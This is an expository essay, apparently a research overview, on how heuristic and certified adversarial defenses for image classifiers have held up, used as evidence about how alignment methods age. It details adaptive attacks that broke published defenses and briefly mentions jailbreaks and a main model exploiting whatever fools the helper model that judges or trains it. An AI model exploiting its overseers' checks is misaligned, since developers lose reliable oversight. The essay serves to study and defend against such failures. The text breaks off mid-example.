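# Certified and Heuristic Adversarial Defenses as Evidence on How Alignment Methods Age

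## Adversarial defenses and the ways a safety method can age

An adversarial defense is a method for making a machine learning model harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. The field took its present shape after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network switch from the correct label for a photograph to a wrong one they had chosen, by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses. Some are supported by tests, and later attacks broke many of these. Others are supported by mathematical proofs. Both kinds have existed long enough for researchers to study how well a safety method holds up as models and attackers change, which also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems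 do what their developers intend.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then moved the pixel values up or down by .007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the pictures. The two photographs look the same to a person.

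What does the damage is the direction of each nudge. Training adjusts a network's internal weights to lower a loss $J$, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Goodfellow and colleagues held the weights $\theta$ fixed, worked out how the loss responds to the input $x$, and pushed every pixel value the way that raises it:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

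Here $\eta$ is the change to the image, $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge. Their explanation of why this works is mostly arithmetic. Take a single unit that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size $m$, then $n$ nudges of size $\epsilon$, each with the same sign as its weight, shift the total by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of values, and a photograph has many. Whether this explanation is complete remains an open question. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues considered the phenomenon not yet fully understood, and theorists were still publishing on it in 2026, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

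Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size left none right. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure gives a much better estimate of the worst case.

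### What the attacker may do

No defense works against an attacker without limits, who could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon or rewrite the network's weights. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues add the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any error or a particular one. For example, someone hiding malware wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse mistake. Carlini and colleagues also argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

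Most research limits the attacker with a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input $x_0$:

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The radius is $\epsilon$, and $p$ determines how distance is measured. Under ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. Under ℓ2 it is Euclidean distance, and under ℓ1 it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the ball for an input of only two numbers as a square under ℓ∞, a circle under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1.

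The choice of norm matters more than these shapes suggest. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an attacker limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 on ImageNet could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Changing every value in an image by one step, which is roughly what happened to the panda, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5 for a 224 by 224 image with three values per pixel. That change fits inside a very small ℓ∞ ball but falls outside the ℓ2 ball, so a proof about the ℓ2 ball would not cover it.

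Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker has the network, its weights and the details of the defense. Carlini and colleagues take this convention from cryptography, where designers following Kerckhoffs' principle assume that the enemy knows how the system works. The defender may keep secret only something like an encryption key, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

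An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defense it targets. Such attacks are needed because a defense may scramble the gradient that an off-the-shelf attack follows, causing the attack to fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

### What supports a claim of robustness

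A model $F$ is robust at an input $x$, for a given norm and radius, when

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\implies\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

One counterexample refutes a claim of robustness, but no number of failed searches proves it, because the ball around a photograph contains far more images than anyone could check.

The only evidence for a heuristic defense, often called an "empirical defense", is that the attacks people tried on it failed. The most prominent heuristic defense is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the worst input changes that an attack can find during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's error rate on inputs made with their own gradient method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against one attack. Cohen and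 colleagues observe that for any single prediction by such a model, the most anyone can claim is that a particular attack failed to change it.

A certified defense comes with a proof, for a given input, that no change allowed by the threat model alters the prediction. This guarantee, called a certificate, is usually a radius around the input within which the prediction cannot change. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Both kinds cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the changes stay within the radius. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, a conference tutorial (Delattre and Cao, 2025), therefore presents certification as a possible way out of an endless cycle of new attacks and new defenses.

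Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a proof shows to be stable at a stated radius. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, the best attacks at that radius flip 30 of the 90, and a verification program proves 45 of the 90 stable. Empirical robust accuracy is then 60%, certified accuracy is 45%, and true robust accuracy at that radius lies between them. A stronger attack can later lower the 60% but not the 45%, which a better proof technique might raise. Mangal and colleagues likewise note that empirical robust accuracy depends on the date of the assessment and the attacks used in it.

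"Heuristic" and "certified" describe the evidence that a network is robust, and the same network can have both kinds. Li and colleagues note that exact verification can later show small networks trained with strong heuristic methods to be highly robust.

### Three forms of ageing

Ageing means the loss of a method's worth over time. A method can be refuted, it can become inapplicable, or it can become irrelevant.

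Refutation is the familiar case, in which someone shows that the claim is false. Suppose a company blurs every image before classifying it and reports that its classifier gets 80% of test images right under attack. A year later, a student writes an attack that takes the blur into account, and the classifier gets only 5% right. The classifier hasn't changed, so the claim was already wrong when the company published it.

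A method becomes inapplicable when developers cannot use it on new models. Suppose a proof technique relies on a limit to how much each layer of a network can amplify a small change, and the next generation of networks contains a layer with no such limit. The technique cannot certify the new networks, and the old certificates, though still valid, cover only networks that nobody runs any more.

A method becomes irrelevant when its claim still holds but no longer covers the threat. Suppose a toll road has certificates showing that its cameras will read the same plate number if no pixel in the image changes by more than two steps. Drivers then avoid the toll by putting tape over a digit. The certificates are still correct, but they don't cover tape, which changes some pixels by more than two steps.

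In their advice to attackers, Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that refute a defense's claim from attacks that show the claim is irrelevant. If a defense claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of norm up to 1.5, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes does not count as a break, though it may well show that the defense is of little use in practice. Certified defenses will therefore appear to fail constantly if every attack outside the threat model is counted as a refutation, but will hardly ever appear to have aged if only attacks that refute the stated claim are counted.

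A safety method can also be irrelevant before the threat changes. Mangal and colleagues report a standing complaint that norm balls are both too weak a threat model, because real attackers have no reason to stay inside one, and too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel. If that complaint is right, many certificates were partly irrelevant from the start. But Mangal and colleagues defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

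A method can avoid one form of ageing and still suffer another. Nobody can refute a certificate unless there is a mistake in the proof or the code, but the certification method may not work on new architectures, and attackers can use attacks the certificate doesn't cover. A training method that needs only a gradient can be used on nearly any new network, even if every robustness figure published with it turns out to be too high. A method can also avoid refutation if its guarantee is never stated exactly, but this should not count in its favor.

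How well a method ages differs from how good it is at any one time. A defense whose claimed robust accuracy falls from 70% to 55% under better attacks has aged worse than one whose proven 40% stays the same, but someone choosing between them today might still reasonably pick the first.

### The conjecture about alignment methods

Alignment researchers develop most of their techniques on current language models. The systems on which those techniques matter most may have a different architecture or training process, or abilities beyond those of their human supervisors. Some researchers expect a good deal of present work, such as behavioural tests and training for honesty, to carry over with modest changes. Others think it obvious that a change of paradigm will invalidate much of it. There is little direct evidence either way, because the techniques are young and few have been through a real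 change of architecture. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes much of the theory as disconnected from actual models, and many of the practical techniques as likely to fail once models become too capable for humans to supervise.

Adversarial defense has a longer record than alignment, with published numbers that attackers later checked. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) presented that record to alignment researchers as a warning. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request but answers a disguised version of it resembles the panda classifier, because both behave well on ordinary inputs and badly in the worst case.

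Adversarial vulnerability can also affect alignment more directly. Many alignment proposals use a helper model to judge or train the main one, and the main model may then benefit from whatever fools the helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates popular alignment agendas on this risk and finds some in all of them and a high level in many, though it describes the ratings as subjective.

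The comparison is weaker when it comes to defining failure, which is necessary both to prove that a defense works and to refute it cleanly. An image has a correct label, so everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Carlini asked his audience what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said that he did not know how to write it.

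A tuned alignment method is one that developers choose and adjust because it improves measured behaviour. It corresponds fairly well to a heuristic defense. A theory-backed alignment method is one that is expected to work because of a theorem or formal argument. It corresponds only roughly to a certified defense, since a certificate applies to a particular network and input, while a theorem about alignment may apply to an idealized system that nobody has built.

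The conjecture is that theory-backed alignment methods age better than tuned ones, meaning they lose less of their value as models, training processes and threats change. The argument for it is that a theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, while measurements describe only the models they were made on. Developers can in principle check a theorem's assumptions on a new model before relying on the theorem. But new models may violate those assumptions. Developers can also retune a method fairly quickly, while a new proof may take years or never be found.

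The conjecture is close to true by definition if we consider only refutation, because a proof rules out counterexamples. The harder test is whether methods with proofs also stay applicable and relevant.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this:

- Re-evaluations, in which researchers attack published defenses again with adaptive attacks, show how often heuristic claims get refuted.
- The proofs themselves fix what a certificate covers and what it would take for one to be wrong.
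- Benchmark records show whether certified methods kept up as models grew, which is a question of applicability.
- Audits look for errors in the software that issues certificates, and for attacks that succeed without leaving the proven radius or that simply ignore it.
- The spread of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, tested both kinds of defense on networks for which their inventors had not designed them.
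- Existing theorems about alignment methods show how closely those methods resemble certified defenses at all. If the resemblance is slight, the record of defenses is weak evidence about alignment, whichever way it points.

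## Re-evaluations of published heuristic defenses

To re-evaluate a defense, researchers obtain or rebuild the published model and design an adaptive attack. They keep the threat model its developers chose, so a successful attack refutes the developers' claim of robustness. Most of the evidence comes from papers published between 2016 and 2020, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all the main ones. These papers mostly use two sets of small images, MNIST (70,000 grayscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 color images of ten kinds of object). On CIFAR-10 the usual threat model is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031, which lets an attacker change every color value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

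### Defensive distillation

An early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores $z_i$, one per class, into probabilities. It does this with the softmax function, which can include a "temperature" $T$:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

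Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, which makes its output probabilities more even, and used those probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. They trained the second network at the same temperature but ran it at $T=1$. A badly written 7 might be labeled "60% seven, 40% one", and they expected such labels to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They tested the second network with an attack that could alter up to 112 pixels to make it output a chosen wrong label. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

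Eight months later, in July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to break the defense. Training divides the scores by $T$, so the network learns to produce scores about $T$ times larger. With $T=100$, the combined size of the scores averaged 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. At $T=1$, scores that large push the top probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues had measured gradients that shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$ and had considered this a strength of the defense.

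Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

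In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from the panda experiment. They seem to have been right about that attack. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner noted that the attack still failed after the temperature correction, for reasons they could not explain. But their own new attacks succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time under each of three distance measures. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the inventors acknowledged that their defense "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant.

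### Re-evaluations of many defenses at once

By 2017 some researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten detectors in the first seven papers to propose this. Six of the ten worked much less well than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know that a detector existed. One of the six caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary images. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

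One detector worked on MNIST by using a statistical difference between natural and adversarially altered digits. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference, but it came from the border pixels and had little to do with adversarial examples. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no blank frame.

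Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences, whose developers claimed, but did not prove, that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the defenses deprived attacks of a usable gradient, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

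Developers then began to test more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none had used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) to find out whether better testing had produced better defenses. Only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, according to Carlini (2020) in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, but the re-evaluation disproved the claims of all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

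The table lists defenses with comparable figures from before and after re-evaluation. Athalye and colleagues did the 2018 re-evaluations, and Tramèr and colleagues did the 2020 ones. Except in the first row, the figures show accuracy under attack. They are for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Defense | Defense published | Re-evaluation published | Claimed | After re-evaluation |
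|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (MNIST) | Nov 2015 | July 2016 | 0.45% of attacks succeed | 96.4% succeed |
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet, ℓ2) | 2018 | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
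| Cascade adversarial training (radius 0.015) | 2018 | 2018 | 16% | 15% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2019 | Feb 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (radius 0.01) | 2019 | Feb 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 2019 | Feb 2020 | about 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2019 | Feb 2020 | about 50% | 32% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | Feb 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
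| Mixup inference | 2020 | Feb 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 2020 | Feb 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Cascade adversarial training has the lowest accuracy in the "Claimed" column, and that figure held up best. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to its developers having tested it with a strong attack, which led them to claim less.

The defenses were broken within a few months to about two years of publication. This delay mostly reflects how long it took someone to check the claims, which were already false when published. Carlini mentions that he and his three co-authors spent about two months on the thirteen defenses. Attack methods did improve over the period, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques for some defenses. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they describe the fault in the original evaluations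 as methodological rather than technical. A well-informed tester could therefore have found the break before publication for most of the thirteen.

### Why the original tests misled

Most attacks on image classifiers repeat a gradient step like the one in the panda experiment many times. A defense that makes the gradient useless to the attacker stops these attacks but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" and describe several ways it happens.

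Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row exactly as it was, and when the row does change, it jumps. There is no useful gradient through such a step. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding, but used a smooth substitute when they computed the gradient. The simplest case is a preprocessing step $g$ that leaves an image roughly unchanged, such as a filter that removes noise. Since $g(x) \approx x$, an attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1 and use

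$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image. The result is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is good enough. With a substitute of this kind, accuracy under thermometer encoding fell from 50% to 0%.

Randomness also hides the gradient. One ICLR 2018 defense randomly resized and zero-padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random setting was of little use for the next. Its developers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random settings at each step, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A long internal computation can also hide the gradient. PixelDefend uses a generative model to repaint an image before classification, and the gradient shrinks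 to almost nothing or explodes over so many operations. An approximate gradient was enough to attack this defense successfully too.

A paper's own results can reveal that a defense hides gradients. A larger radius should always help the attacker, and unlimited changes should reduce any defense's accuracy to zero. An attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this last check. The original paper reported 80% accuracy against its attack with full access, but adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%.

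In other cases, the gradients were usable but the attack maximized the wrong loss. Increasing the loss should bring an attack closer to success. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers tested it by searching for images that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attack can do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and maximized its score relative to the other classes, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had expected the defense to resist their attacks because its developers "seemed to have done everything right".

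The simplest mistake was stopping attacks too early. The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Its developers tested it against many attacks, but several were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times as large, accuracy dropped from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

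The error-correcting codes defense combined several of these problems. It borrows an idea from data transmission, where extra digits let a receiver repair a damaged message. Each of the ten classes gets a codeword, a row of zeros and ones. A separately trained network predicts each digit, and the system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. An attacker would have to fool many networks at once, each trained on a different task. The developers reported 57% accuracy at radius 0.031.

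The paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy at radius 0.5, which should have been a warning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that radius can turn every picture into the same plain gray, and no classifier can then get 40% right across ten equally common classes. The paper instead argued that the fall in accuracy at large radii showed that its defense was not hiding gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in how the code computed the loss. It passed each network's output through a function that squeezed it between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm. These operations are harmless in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision made the gradients unreliable. When they removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and replaced the standard loss with a better-behaved one, accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted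 each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each attempt from five random starts, and kept any adversarial example found during the attack, which reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

Many adaptive attacks failed even though the tools to succeed already existed, partly because developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own. For example, the developers of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, tried two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than the ordinary attack they were meant to improve on. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random deletions and lowered ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

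Carlini adds that developers have little to gain from a strong test. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that no conference will accept. Reviewers don't reliably catch weak tests, because too few of them know how to evaluate defenses. He found it most worrying that the thirteen defenses had failed in the same way as the ICLR 2018 defenses, by making gradient descent hard, even though their authors had argued at length that this wasn't happening. The paper's case studies are more varied. Ensemble diversity was broken mainly by running the attack for more steps, and asymmetrical adversarial training showed no sign of hiding its gradient. But he is right that none of the defenses failed in a new way.

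### Theory that did not bear on the claim

The papers proposing several of the broken defenses included mathematics. This matters when comparing them with theory-backed methods, because a paper can contain correct theorems and still give no guarantee of robustness to attacks.

Papernot and colleagues supported defensive distillation partly with a derivation of how the output probabilities respond to a change in the input at temperature $T$. If the scores stay fixed, the response shrinks as $T$ grows, with a factor of $1/T$ in front. The derivation is correct, but training does not leave the scores fixed. Carlini and Wagner showed that the network learns scores about $T$ times larger, which cancels the $1/T$ factor. The deployed network also runs at $T=1$, where the derivation doesn't apply. Papernot and colleagues gave an intuition for why the benefit should carry over to $T=1$ and wrote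 that further formal analysis was needed.

Their second argument used a theorem from learning theory, under which a learning method generalizes if it fits its training data well and if replacing one training example hardly changes the result. "Generalizes" here means that the network does well on new images drawn from the same source as the training images. An attacker doesn't draw images from that source, so even a complete proof would have left the security claim open. The proof was also incomplete; the authors acknowledged that they had not strictly shown that distillation improves generalization.

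One of the ten detectors relied on the maximum mean discrepancy test, which checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The exact test provably detects any difference, but it takes too long to compute, so researchers use an approximation without that guarantee. Carlini and Wagner ran the approximate test on 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, made without trying to evade the detector, and it found no significant difference between them and natural images.

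The Max-Mahalanobis defense is the clearest case among the thirteen. It changes what a network learns to do. An ordinary classifier learns to give the correct class a high score. This one learns to map each image to a point $g(x)$ near a fixed center $\mu_y$ that belongs to the correct class $y$, by reducing the loss

$$L(g(x), y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x) - \mu_y\|_2$$

The defense assigns a new image to the class with the nearest center. The paper contains a lot of theory and many proofs, which Tramèr and colleagues call "mostly unrelated to the actual defense proposal". It is also one of the three papers without an adaptive attack.

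Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest score was near 0 and the others were near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, which researchers had broken in 2016, so they divided the scores by a constant, as those researchers had done. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 24% to 18%. Rescaling should not change the result of a sound test, so the drop suggested that the test was unreliable. They then replaced the standard loss with one based on the defense's own geometry. For each wrong class $t$, they searched for a small change to the input that moves $g(x)$ toward the center $\mu_t$, by minimizing $\|g(x)-\mu_t\|_2^2$. Accuracy fell below 0.5%. The attack follows almost directly from the network's classification rule, and one can find it without reading the proofs.

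Defense-GAN, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, on the assumption that the model cannot produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the model can produce, so the defense would have 0% accuracy if it always found the closest image. Its actual search is imperfect, and this flaw limited their attack to a 45% success rate, making Defense-GAN the only one of the seven defenses that they did not break completely.

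None of the theorems in these cases turned out to be false, but they didn't prove robustness inside the ball, which was the claim users cared about.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. The version that lasted is due to Madry and colleagues, whose ICLR 2018 paper treats training as a contest between the network and an attacker:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta) \right]$$

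The inner part finds the change $\delta$ within the ball that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss small on average. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving back to the edge of the ball whenever it steps outside.

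Athalye and colleagues attacked the resulting network and measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, which was consistent with the original claims. They noted that Madry and colleagues had already run all the checks for hidden gradients. The method does not hide the gradient, and a poor gradient would spoil its training.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues were still using adversarial training as a baseline, and several newer defenses fell short of it. For example, ME-Net combined with adversarial training reached 32% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same type reaches over 40%. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues still called adversarial training the predominant defense.

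This record supports the principle of training against the worst change one can find, but not every result researchers have obtained with it. The formula uses the maximum over the whole ball, while training uses whatever change a particular attack finds. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training seemed to reach 80% accuracy, but its developers had trained it on an attack that couldn't cope with the encoding. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero to deliberately disrupt the gradient. When this defense was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16% on re-evaluation.

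To make such numbers comparable, researchers now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. It is the default test on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. A fixed test helps prevent evaluations with short or badly set-up attacks, which caused many of the failures described here, but it can't replace an attack designed for a specific defense. Four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied had also been evaluated with AutoAttack. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the attack designed for the defense broke it completely. A high place on the ranking is therefore better evidence of robustness for a plainly trained network, which has no special obstacles to an attack, than for one with unusual components.

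Zimmerli and colleagues cite a scaling study on CIFAR-10 that puts the ceiling on robust accuracy near 90%, partly because some images altered at this radius also fool people. In that study, robust accuracy increased with model size and training set size. The principle has therefore aged well in a second sense, because developers have been able to apply more data and computing power without changing it.

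Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kind of change it was trained on, which may not be the kind it later faces. Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other distance measures. Zimmerli and colleagues found something similar with much coarser changes. Networks they trained on photographs overlaid with colored geometric patterns coped with new arrangements of the patterns, but not with new colors.

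### What the failures imply about other defenses

None of the thirteen claims survived. Suppose the thirteen were a random and independent draw from all published heuristic defenses, and that a share $p$ of those defenses would survive a re-evaluation. The chance that all thirteen fail is then $(1-p)^{13}$, which drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

This would give a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the survival rate. That bound does not reliably describe the field as a whole, because the defenses were not a random sample and were not independent of each other.

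Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, since acceptance meant that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. They wanted each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two had the same basis or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. They fixed the list before they knew the results and reported on every defense on it, so they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

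It is unclear which way these rules bias the result. Carlini estimates that each of the most recent conferences received between fifty and a hundred defenses, and one hopes the accepted ones were better than average. But the paper is a tutorial on how to attack defenses, so its authors had reason to prefer instructive targets. They suspected from the start that one of the thirteen would break easily, and they chose another because it resembled defenses that attackers had already broken. The sample also contains no plain adversarial training, so it represents new ideas for heuristic defenses better than it represents heuristic defenses in general.

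The bigger problem is that the thirteen results are not independent. Three of the papers have the same first author, and three of the defenses are ensembles of several networks. More importantly, the developers shared testing habits, such as running a standard attack for only a few steps. When one bad habit causes several failures, those failures are better evidence about the habit than about how often a new idea works. If the thirteen results were equivalent to only six independent draws, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 39%. Six is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right number.

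The ICLR 2018 study has a better design for this purpose, because Athalye and colleagues included every defense that fit their criteria. Two of the nine survived, or 22%. If those nine were a random sample of a larger population, the 95% interval for the survival rate would run from about 3% to 60%. Both survivors are versions of adversarial training, so counting ideas instead of papers gives one survivor among eight.

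Some defenses kept some robustness even though their published claims were refuted. Training on ME-Net's damaged and reconstructed images produced a network whose accuracy under attack Tramèr and colleagues could not push below 10%, even without the rest of the defense. This is unusual for a network trained without any attack. Asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37% accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, kept 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network it was added to had 42.5% on its own. Tramèr and colleagues don't rule out that some version of these techniques works, but they think its developers would need a much stronger test to show it.

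Most heuristic defenses never get an independent re-evaluation. Each conference receives fifty to a hundred defense submissions, and only a few people specialize in breaking them, so a defense can stay unbroken for years because nobody has tried. The 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training is therefore more trustworthy than a higher figure that only a defense's own developers have checked.

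## What a robustness certificate proves

A certificate replaces the search for an adversarial example with a calculation that covers every input in the ball at once. The calculation usually concerns the margin, which is the score of the predicted class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)$$

The prediction stays the same throughout the ball if the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. To prove this, a certificate needs a lower bound on that margin. An attack computes the margin only at the points it visits, so it gives an upper bound instead.

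Computing the smallest margin exactly is rarely practical. Mangal and colleagues note that exact certification of deep networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with network size. Most certifiers therefore compute a lower limit on the margin, which may be well below the true value. They are sound, meaning they certify only robust inputs, but incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a robust input. The main methods are bound propagation, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

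### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input may take and works out, layer by layer, the range each unit in the network may take. The simplest version uses plain intervals. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its center $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$ changes them as follows:

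$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix with every minus sign removed. Many networks apply ReLU after such a layer, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the new interval.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

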